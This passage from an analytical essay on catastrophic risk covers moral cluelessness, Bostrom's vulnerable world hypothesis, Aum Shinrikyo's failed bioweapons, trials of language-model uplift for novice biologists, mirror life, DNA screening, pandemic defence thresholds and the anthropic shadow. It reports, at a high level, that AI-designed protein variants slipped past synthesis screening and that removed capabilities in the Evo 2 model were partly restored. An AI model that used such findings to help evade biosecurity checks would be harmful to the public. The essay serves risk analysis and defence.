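There is no good way to measure *q* from past reversals. People write papers about arguments that overturn a conclusion and forget most of those that don't, so a list of famous cases will make reversals seem more common than they are.

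### Cluelessness

As long as *q* is below one-half, the formula favours the present verdict at least slightly. Several philosophers doubt that even this slight preference is justified. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we can foresee only a tiny part of our acts' effects, because nearly any act can change who comes into existence. Delaying a driver for a few seconds may change when a couple conceive, and therefore which child they have. That child's descendants could affect the world for thousands of years.

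A common reply is that such effects cancel out in expectation, since there is no more reason to expect a future tyrant if the driver stops than if they don't. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases where we have no evidence either way, but not for what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Being unable to weigh the effects is no reason to think they are equal. Economic growth, for example, might make countries more willing to cooperate, but it also speeds up the development of dangerous technologies. Bostrom said in his 2014 talk that he found it very difficult to tell whether faster growth was good or bad.

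Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) explored what this could mean for choices between charities. He considers a rule that permits an option unless another is better on every reasonable way of assigning probabilities. Suppose a policy saves 100 lives now, but might raise or lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by up to one in a million. Its total effect could range from 900 expected deaths to 1,100 expected lives saved, so the rule permits both adopting the policy and doing nothing. The rule would still permit both if the policy saved another 50 lives now, although that would plainly be an improvement. The two options are therefore not equally good, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.

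DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further by considering outcomes that we have not thought of. He calls this problem unawareness, and includes in it outcomes that we can describe only very vaguely, such as "misaligned AIs take over". His argument has three premises:

- An impartial altruist has a reason to prefer one act to another only if they can in some sense expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
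- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we cannot say how this ideal version would rank the acts.
- Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

Impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing therefore never gives us a reason to choose one act over another. We still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

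*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) replaces a single expected value with a range that allows for unawareness. We can apply the same idea to the sign-reversal formula. If there are five undiscovered considerations and *q* could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance that the present verdict is right runs from 0.66 to just under one-half. Someone who could rule out values of *q* above one-half would still have a reason to follow the verdict. One argument for ruling them out is that a person who expected the next consideration to reverse their view should change it already. DiGiovanni would answer that the evidence may not support any definite expectation.

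Critics say that people must choose anyway, and that their best guesses are probably better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not create an impartial reason for the choice, and that success at forecasting elections or wars over the next few years is weak evidence of success over billions of years. He also rejects the claim that unknown effects cancel out, because discovering one should change what we expect of the rest. One commenter welcomed this, since we could then correct our estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in different directions, and that it is unclear what the correction should be.

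Another objection is that people make good everyday decisions despite incomplete models and many surprises. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks everyday decisions differ because we understand the relevant mechanisms and have a record of success. This seems right when comparing buying lunch with steering a galactic civilisation, but it does not establish that we are clueless about every long-run comparison. He says only that we are "probably" clueless about any two acts at present, which would include starting a nuclear war and not starting one. Someone who finds this incredible may reasonably doubt a premise, though Trammell's violent world shows that even whether preventing a war is good or bad depends on what the future would be like.

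### Whether cautious strategies escape the problem

Bostrom suggested several ways to act when crucial considerations may be missing. The simplest is to put less confidence in any new argument than it seems to deserve, since another may follow. This fits the table, where the value of acting falls from 100 to 7.8, but it doesn't help in deciding how to act on the confidence that remains.

He also recommends avoiding hasty, irreversible acts. The most ambitious version would be a long reflection, in which humanity settled its main moral questions before making irreversible choices. Keeping options open is valuable if the people who hold them later will choose well. But in the futures that most need correction, the people in charge often do not want to correct anything, like the contented owners of digital workers. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it does to people who die before a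 cure arrives.

Bostrom's most general suggestion is to build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. In the example with five undiscovered considerations, acting now has an expected value of 7.8. If wiser successors would find all five, leaving the resources to them would be better as long as the chance of their using those resources for the wrong policy was below about 46 per cent. This wide margin gives anyone willing to make such estimates a strong reason to prefer learning to acting. But the argument works only if we can tell which measures produce wiser successors. A programme that made researchers better informed might mainly bring forward a dangerous technology, as the secretary's mailing list might. Bostrom admits that a crucial consideration could show capacity-building to be a mistake too. For similar reasons, DiGiovanni rejects the general strategy of leaving the problem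 to the future.

Another option is to favour acts that look good on many moral views. Bostrom describes a "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and they bargain over what to do. International peace might win support from utilitarians, defenders of individual rights and people who care only about the living. This approach protects against trusting one known view too much, but much less against a fact that supporters of every view have overlooked.

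These strategies are therefore reasonable responses to ordinary uncertainty, and to the reversal formula as long as *q* is below one-half. But someone who accepts all three of DiGiovanni's premises cannot justify them this way, because each strategy needs at least one judgement about long-run effects that the premises rule out.

A more direct reply is to set aside the people for whom it is indeterminate which act is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé propose this approach, which *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses. If a bed net would protect a child from malaria, and its effects on people in the distant future are indeterminate, the benefit to the child decides the matter. This approach gives definite advice without claiming to know the far future, but it will usually favour helping people now. An altruist who hoped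 to influence the next billion years would have to give up much of that aim.

The answer can also depend on how one groups the effects. Suppose an act will give one of two people 10 units of wellbeing and take 5 from the other, and we have no idea who will gain. If we considered each person separately, we would set both aside because their individual prospects are indeterminate, even though the pair is certain to gain 5 units overall. A second version of the proposal, which looks for the largest groups with a determinate result, would count the pair together. DiGiovanni's main doubt about the whole approach is that such groupings seem arbitrary. An altruist who defends one would have to explain why a benefit that is certain for the pair should or should not count when it is uncertain for each person.

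## Whether destructive power is spreading faster than defence

People can study how dangerous a technology is becoming over a few decades, even if they cannot foresee the effects of their acts over a billion years. In the vulnerable world hypothesis, the danger depends on how much harm one small group can do, how many groups can do it, and how fast defences improve.

Growth in the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe does not by itself show that the world is becoming more vulnerable, because attacks may also become less likely or less deadly. Suppose that 100 groups could each start an epidemic that kills ten million people, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The expected toll is 100 × 0.01 × 10 million, or ten million deaths a year. If the number of groups rises to 1,000, the expected toll rises tenfold. But if better defences also cut the deaths from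 each epidemic to one million, the expected toll stays at ten million a year.

Biology is the most important test. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that biological weapons are the only existing weapons that could directly threaten humanity's survival and that terrorists could even plausibly make and use on their own, because living things copy themselves. According to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. Biotechnology might one day give thousands of people that power.

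### How many people would want to

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The second world is more dangerous if somebody there would use the weapon and nobody in the first would, even though it has fewer weapons and a smaller share of its people can reach them.

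Nobody has a reliable count of the people who want to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that a population of eight billion includes at least a handful. If a handful means eight, that is one person in a billion. Bostrom guessed that the apocalyptic residual was more than one in a million. The two groups are slightly different, since someone might destroy a city without wanting to end humanity, but the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

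The urgency of the danger can depend on how likely each person or organisation with destructive power is to use it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supposes that 2,755 people or organisations could each create a plague that ends civilisation, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 251 years. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance instead, it would have an even chance of lasting about 250,000 years.

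Surveys of cruelty are a poor way to estimate how many people would plot to kill everyone. *What is malevolence?* reports that more than 16 per cent of over 37,000 respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. But agreeing with a questionnaire statement is very different from spending years on such a plot.

The number of willing attackers also depends on how many people an attack requires. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a lone person may want to end the world because of despair or a delusion, but that a group usually needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies would motivate a group to do this. Some groups believe they must destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, and some extreme environmentalists want to rid the planet of people. A philosopher might want to end all suffering by ending all life, but no known group has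 explicitly adopted this aim.

An ideology can also limit which weapons a group would use. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it would not have wanted a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable. If one person could cause the destruction alone, the need for allies and the limits of a shared ideology would offer little protection. Easier technology could therefore enlarge the apocalyptic residual as well as give its existing members more power.

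### Why Aum Shinrikyo fell short

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group with both an apocalyptic motive and serious resources. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, in a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that work. The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

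After the cult lost badly in the parliamentary elections of 1990, Asahara ordered a biological weapons programme. He had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons, and the head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Several times between 1990 and 1993, members released material in the Tokyo area that they hoped would kill large numbers of people. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

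Bleek thinks the cult most probably never obtained a harmful strain of the bacteria it wanted. Even with one, it would have had trouble growing the bacteria, protecting its own members and spreading the material. Some of the difficulty came from the need for tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can hardly get from a book. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." With chemical weapons, he added, someone with the right training can follow the recipe. Asahara suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

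Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons counts against the view that a determined group could already cause a catastrophe with biology, since the cult had money, motive and several years to work on it. But much of the failure came from the cult's mistakes, and a more competent group might do better. A single case is also weak evidence about the odds, because even if groups like Aum had a one-in-three chance of success, the first to try would probably fail.

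Other parts of the story support Bostrom. The cult kept trying after repeated failures, and the police did not discover the programme while it was running. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the releases, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Limited preventive policing is part of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, and here it occurred in a rich and orderly country.

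The case also gives a rough idea of how rare such people are. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the cult's crimes, and many others probably helped without knowing the purpose of their work. A dozen people in a country of about 125 million is one in ten million, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. Few countries have had a comparable group, so the worldwide share of people who have acted this way is much lower. But counting only people who acted leaves out anyone who would have done so with an easier weapon.

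*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in that time. These failed predictions are a reason to be cautious about similar forecasts today, though they cannot rule out a sudden increase in what small groups can do.

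### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If practical skill was Aum's main obstacle, an AI system that could answer a beginner's questions might help remove it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

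Few people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the people with AI help got further. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks. They had expected 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rate they saw, a trial of this size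 had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The AI models gave good instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments. People with access to AI and people without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with access became less convinced that AI helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

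This result is the best direct evidence that AI had not removed the practical barrier by mid-2025. If each attacker's chance of success were multiplied by 1.4, successful attacks would become 40 per cent more common, a small change compared with the thousandfold uncertainty about how many people would attack. The work in the trial was also easier than a real attacker's, who would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the separate tasks into one project.

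In other ways the trial may understate the danger. The participants used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of training in how to use them. They were also beginners, whereas the head of Aum's programme had studied virology. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The review also describes a later analysis arguing that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that newer models can give accurate guidance for a comparable procedure.

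AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI help did better than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of digital biology tasks, and that their answers were 4.16 times as accurate. The novices with AI help also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did even better when they worked alone.

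These findings are compatible because a project's slowest step limits how fast it can go. Suppose something takes six months to design and two years to make. If AI cuts the design time to one month, the project still takes 25 months. The gain would matter far more if machines could also do the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people did by hand. If such systems became cheap and widely available, the trial would no longer be a good guide, because an attacker might not need manual skill.

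*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts were asked to suppose that AI had several new capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of such an epidemic in that period would be 14 per cent at the lower estimate and 53 per cent at the higher one.

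The increase supports the idea that AI could make biology more dangerous, but Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is about 12,000 times higher than 100,000 deaths. Experts may also expect too much of AI. Experts and forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI help would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial, more than five times the actual share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters with a strong general record were more accurate than the specialists. After learning the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

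### How many people could do it

In testimony to the US Congress, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) estimated that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to acquire one soon. He feared that scientists would identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic and publish their findings, which would show everyone with the right skills which viruses to make. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* forecasts that tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the necessary information within a decade.

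Information is only part of what someone needs to cause mass destruction. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* uses scientific publications as a rough measure of how many people might be able to end civilisation. About 180,000 authors published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had that ability, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it each year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 39 years. But the model is meant to include only people who can both make a weapon and deliver it. If one author in a thousand could do both, the figure would be about 39,000 years.

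These numbers support the hypothesis only if the gap between knowing a technique and being able to carry out a whole attack is small. Aum's failure and the laboratory trial suggest that the gap has been large. Esvelt's forecast could still come true, because he is concerned with people who already have laboratory skills, who are the most likely to lack only information.

AI-enabled biological tools are spreading quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. More dangerous tools were no less accessible than the others, which suggests that developers were not basing their release decisions on risk.

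Once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it, so an open model is rather like a ball that nobody can put back into the urn. Developers can try to make such models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

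The tools are also becoming more capable. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. But no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that then worked as intended. Chan and colleagues stress that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a catastrophic pathogen would need several rare properties at once. The spread of such tools makes the hypothesis somewhat more probable, but far fewer people could use them to devastate civilisation than have access to them.

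### Mirror life

Mirror life is a possible biological danger that would depend less on how many people could create it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to detect it. If it escaped, it might spread as a dangerous infection or an invasive species that disrupted ecosystems.

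Nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have made mirror-image proteins and parts of a cell's machinery, and that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. In December 2024, scientists called for a halt to research on mirror life until people understood the risks better and had proper safeguards. AI might speed up the work, although models would have little data on mirror molecules to learn from.

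No group can currently make a mirror organism, but if the warnings are right, a single release could do enormous harm. The first people to succeed would probably be highly trained scientists who meant no harm. The early danger would therefore be more like one of Bostrom's accidents (Type-0) than his easy weapons (Type-1), although it could become an easy weapon if the method later spread.

Mirror life is some of the best evidence that the urn may contain a black ball, since scientists who study the technology think it could be catastrophic. But they noticed the danger long before anyone could create a mirror organism, and they asked everyone not to make one. The world may also lose few benefits by holding back. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because they are more stable and less likely to provoke the immune system, and researchers can develop these without creating a whole organism.

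The case suggests that avoiding a black ball need not depend on luck, as Bostrom thinks it has so far. But scientists in every country have to keep refraining from the research for as long as the danger lasts, and a single laboratory that went ahead could make the others' restraint useless.

### How fast defence improves

DNA synthesis is a natural place for a defence because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. Many companies check customers' orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, but this screening is less effective than it used to be. Researchers showed that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that existing screening did not reliably detect. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised methods detected substantially more of them.

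The episode shows that defenders can sometimes repair a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, though not that they will always be able to. Chan and colleagues want companies to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and to verify who is ordering it. They also say that screening practices differ greatly between companies, and that machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would need secure screening built in. The SecureDNA system can check an order without revealing the customer's sequence or the list of hazards, which removes one reason for companies and customers to resist screening.

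Better screening reduces the number of people who can obtain a pathogen, and other defences reduce the harm it can do after its release. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues recommend reliable protective equipment, ventilation and germicidal lights in buildings, and faster development of cures. AI can also help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

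How much such measures achieve depends on a threshold. Suppose that each infected person would pass a disease to *R* others if nobody had any protection, and that protective measures prevent a share *d* of those infections. Each case then causes the following number of new ones at the start of an outbreak:

*R*(1 − *d*)

If this number is below 1, the outbreak shrinks and dies out. The table shows what happens when *R* is 3, using a standard simple model in which nobody is immune at first and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

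| Infections prevented | New cases per case | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 58 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.2 | 31 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 0.9 | Close to zero |

Raising protection from zero to 50 per cent spares 36 people in every hundred from infection, and raising it to 70 per cent spares the remaining 58. A society could therefore spend heavily on defence, see disappointing results and conclude that attackers had a permanent advantage, when a little more spending would have stopped the outbreak.

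Attackers could respond with a more contagious disease, which has a higher *R*. To stop an outbreak, the share of infections prevented, *d*, has to be above 1 − 1/*R*, which is 67 per cent when *R* is 3, 83 per cent when it is 6 and 92 per cent when it is 12. Each doubling of *R* halves the share of infections that defenders can miss. They can still stop the outbreak in principle, but as *R* rises their defence eventually has to be almost perfect, which is why Esvelt wants systems that prevent nearly all infections.

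The number of attackers matters much less for some defences than for others. If a hundred groups each released a different virus, researchers might need a hundred vaccines, and they could not begin most of that work until they knew what the viruses were. But good masks and clean indoor air, which people could prepare in advance, would work against all the viruses that spread through the air. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* calls it a truism that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology. That reasonably describes vaccines against an unknown disease, but physical barriers need not lag.

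These barriers are therefore the strongest technical argument against a permanent Type-1 vulnerability in biology. They could make a release far less destructive even if tens of thousands of people could carry one out, and they don't require monitoring those people. However, recommending protective equipment doesn't ensure that people have it at home. The equipment would also be less useful against something that spread through soil and wildlife, as a mirror organism might. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that terrorists with modest abilities could sabotage protective measures, although this would threaten humanity's survival only in very unusual circumstances.

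Apart from an actual attack, the result of a similar laboratory trial with current AI models would change the estimate most, preferably a trial that included people with some training in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed. In that case, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. With groups of the same size, about 25 of the 77 people with AI help would complete the core tasks, compared with four in the original trial, and such a difference would almost certainly be clear even in a small trial. If much better models still made little difference, that would be strong evidence that practical skill is a lasting barrier, at least until machines can do the laboratory work themselves.

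## What survival so far shows, and whether risk will fall

No invention has devastated civilisation so far, including nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. Our run of safe draws is consistent with an urn that holds no black balls and with one that holds several we have been lucky enough not to draw.

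The record can still help us judge whether we survived because the risk was low or because we were lucky. Suppose that the risk of devastation since the 1940s was either 1 per cent or 20 per cent per decade, and that both seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of getting through eight decades is 92 per cent at the lower risk and 17 per cent at the higher one. After eight safe decades, the probability that we live in the riskier world has fallen from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent, so luck remains possible but low risk is the more likely explanation.

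### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. Suppose we begin with no idea what share of the balls is black, and treat every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance of *n* safe draws in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of one more is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the next draw is safe, which leaves this chance that it is black:

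1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession implies that after a thousand safe inventions, the next one has a one-in-1,002 chance of being a black ball. But the chance of at least one black ball among the next thousand inventions is almost exactly one-half. The same is true of a million safe inventions and the million after them. Someone who follows the rule can therefore never be confident that the future will be safe for as long as the past was.

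This result depends on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. If we instead assign a probability of one-half to that possibility and spread the other half evenly over every possible share of black balls, a thousand safe draws reduce the probability that there is any black ball to one in 1,002. The same draws that supported only even odds under the first assumption now support near-certain safety.

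The rule also assumes that later draws are like earlier ones. The safety of the plough and the printing press shows very little about engineered viruses. If we count only inventions that could plausibly have killed a billion people, there may have been three so far, and the rule gives a one-in-five chance that the next such invention is a black ball. To use the rule, we have to decide which inventions to count, and that requires already having some view about which ones are dangerous.

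### The anthropic shadow

Survival is unusual evidence because an extinct species cannot record its own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of very deadly events. If a supervolcano erupted on half of 1,000 inhabited planets and one in ten of the affected populations survived, 550 planets would still be inhabited, and only 50 of them would have an eruption in their past. The survivors would find eruptions on about 9 per cent of their planets, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

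The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this mainly to natural hazards, but also to physics experiments. Other physicists had argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues answer that if such collisions could destroy a planet, only people on planets that had escaped could make this argument.

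Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so our survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Tegmark and Bostrom try to avoid this problem by using the Earth's age. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that the process is rare, occurring at a rate of less than one in a billion per year.

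Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and that this cancels the bias Ćirković and colleagues describe. Suppose that a species has lived through eleven periods, during which there was one eruption, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving any given eruption. The true rate might be one eruption in eleven periods, as the record suggests, or one in two.

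| | Rate of 1 in 11 | Rate of 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of surviving all eleven periods** | 39 per cent | 0.14 per cent |
| **Chance that a survivor finds exactly one eruption** | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| **Chance of both** | 3.9 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a history with a single eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common as if they are rare. But survival is about 280 times as likely if they are rare, so the evidence overall favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1.

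What someone can infer depends on the evidence she has, even if she could not have had different evidence. Thomas illustrates this by changing a familiar example that partly explains the appeal of the idea of the shadow. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes catches only long fish, and learns nothing about how many small ones the pond contains. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, although she still could not have caught one.

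Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and would have seen humans die out if they had. If she sees that they have survived, she should conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows everything she knows differs only in knowing that he is the human, and Thomas cannot see why this should change the human's estimate of the risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the ordinary way of estimating risks from the past is probably fine, though its author suspects he may be missing something because so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow.

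People on dangerous planets who trust their record of survival will always be wrong, as a defender of the anthropic shadow can point out, but there are few such people. If 1,000 planets face a 1 per cent risk of extinction per period and another 1,000 face a 50 per cent risk, then after ten periods about 900 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, compared with about one of the dangerous ones. The objection is stronger for someone who was already almost sure that every planet is dangerous, because they would expect few safe planets. Thomas also expects some philosophers to reject his assumption that we can reason about the chance of a disaster in the ordinary way even when the disaster affects how many people exist. His argument seems right for anyone who accepts that assumption and was not already almost sure that every planet is dangerous.

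### Disasters that leave survivors

Observer selection matters much less for the vulnerable world hypothesis. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would leave billions of people to write about it. If there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody survives to study the record, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* gives a correction of half a per cent, compared with the earlier factor of 5.5. So even someone who rejects Thomas's argument can treat the absence of self-inflicted devastation as good evidence, and as better evidence than the absence of extinction.

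The relevant record is short. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year. Nuclear weapons, however, have existed for only 81 years. If the yearly risk of devastation had been above about 3.6 per cent over that time, we would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it, so we can be fairly sure that the average risk was lower. But at 0.5 per cent a year, we would have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding devastation so far, and the risk over a century would still be about 39 per cent.

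Near misses could add to this short record. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to use it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

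People disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Some people think they show that civilisation's survival depended on one person's judgement. Sceptics answer that witnesses differ about how serious the submarine's captain was about firing, and that Petrov's superiors could have waited for radar confirmation before deciding anything. A single torpedo would also have devastated civilisation only if both sides had then escalated.

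The absence of nuclear war is evidence about how close these incidents came. Suppose there have been ten. If each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten was about one in a thousand. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was 60 per cent. Most of the incidents were therefore probably less close than the most alarming accounts suggest. But the overall risk could still be very high even if sceptics are right about every famous incident. Ten incidents in 81 years, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, imply a risk of about 0.6 per cent a year, or 46 per cent over a century.

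### What a constant risk does to the value of the future

If the risk stays high, preventing a catastrophe now may do surprisingly little for the far future. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows this with a model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing has value after extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is:

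*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four times the value of one century. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Survivors gain the present century, worth *v*, and a future with the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the gain is:

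*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The answer does not depend on the size of the risk. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and removing this century's risk completely is worth *v*, however large it was. A higher risk puts more lives at stake now, but it also means that anyone saved will probably not survive long.

Thorstad tries several ways to avoid this result. One is to assume that each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth is a hundred times as valuable as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only half of *v* when it is 20 per cent. Another is to reduce the risk in every future century, which does not help much either. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, a permanent cut of one-tenth is worth five-ninths of *v*, and one of nine-tenths is worth 45*v*.

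Removing this century's risk is worth much more if we live in a time of perils, when risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent and every later century's is 0.1 per cent. Survivors can then expect *v* from this century and 999*v* from the rest. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting that 1,000*v* by 20 percentage points, which is worth 200*v* instead of *v*. The next table shows what removing this century's risk is worth if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher.

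| Centuries at a risk of 20 per cent | Later risk of 1 per cent | Later risk of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 8.8*v* | 82.5*v* |
| 10 | 3.6*v* | 27.7*v* |
| 20 | 1.3*v* | 3.9*v* |
| 50 | *v* | *v* |

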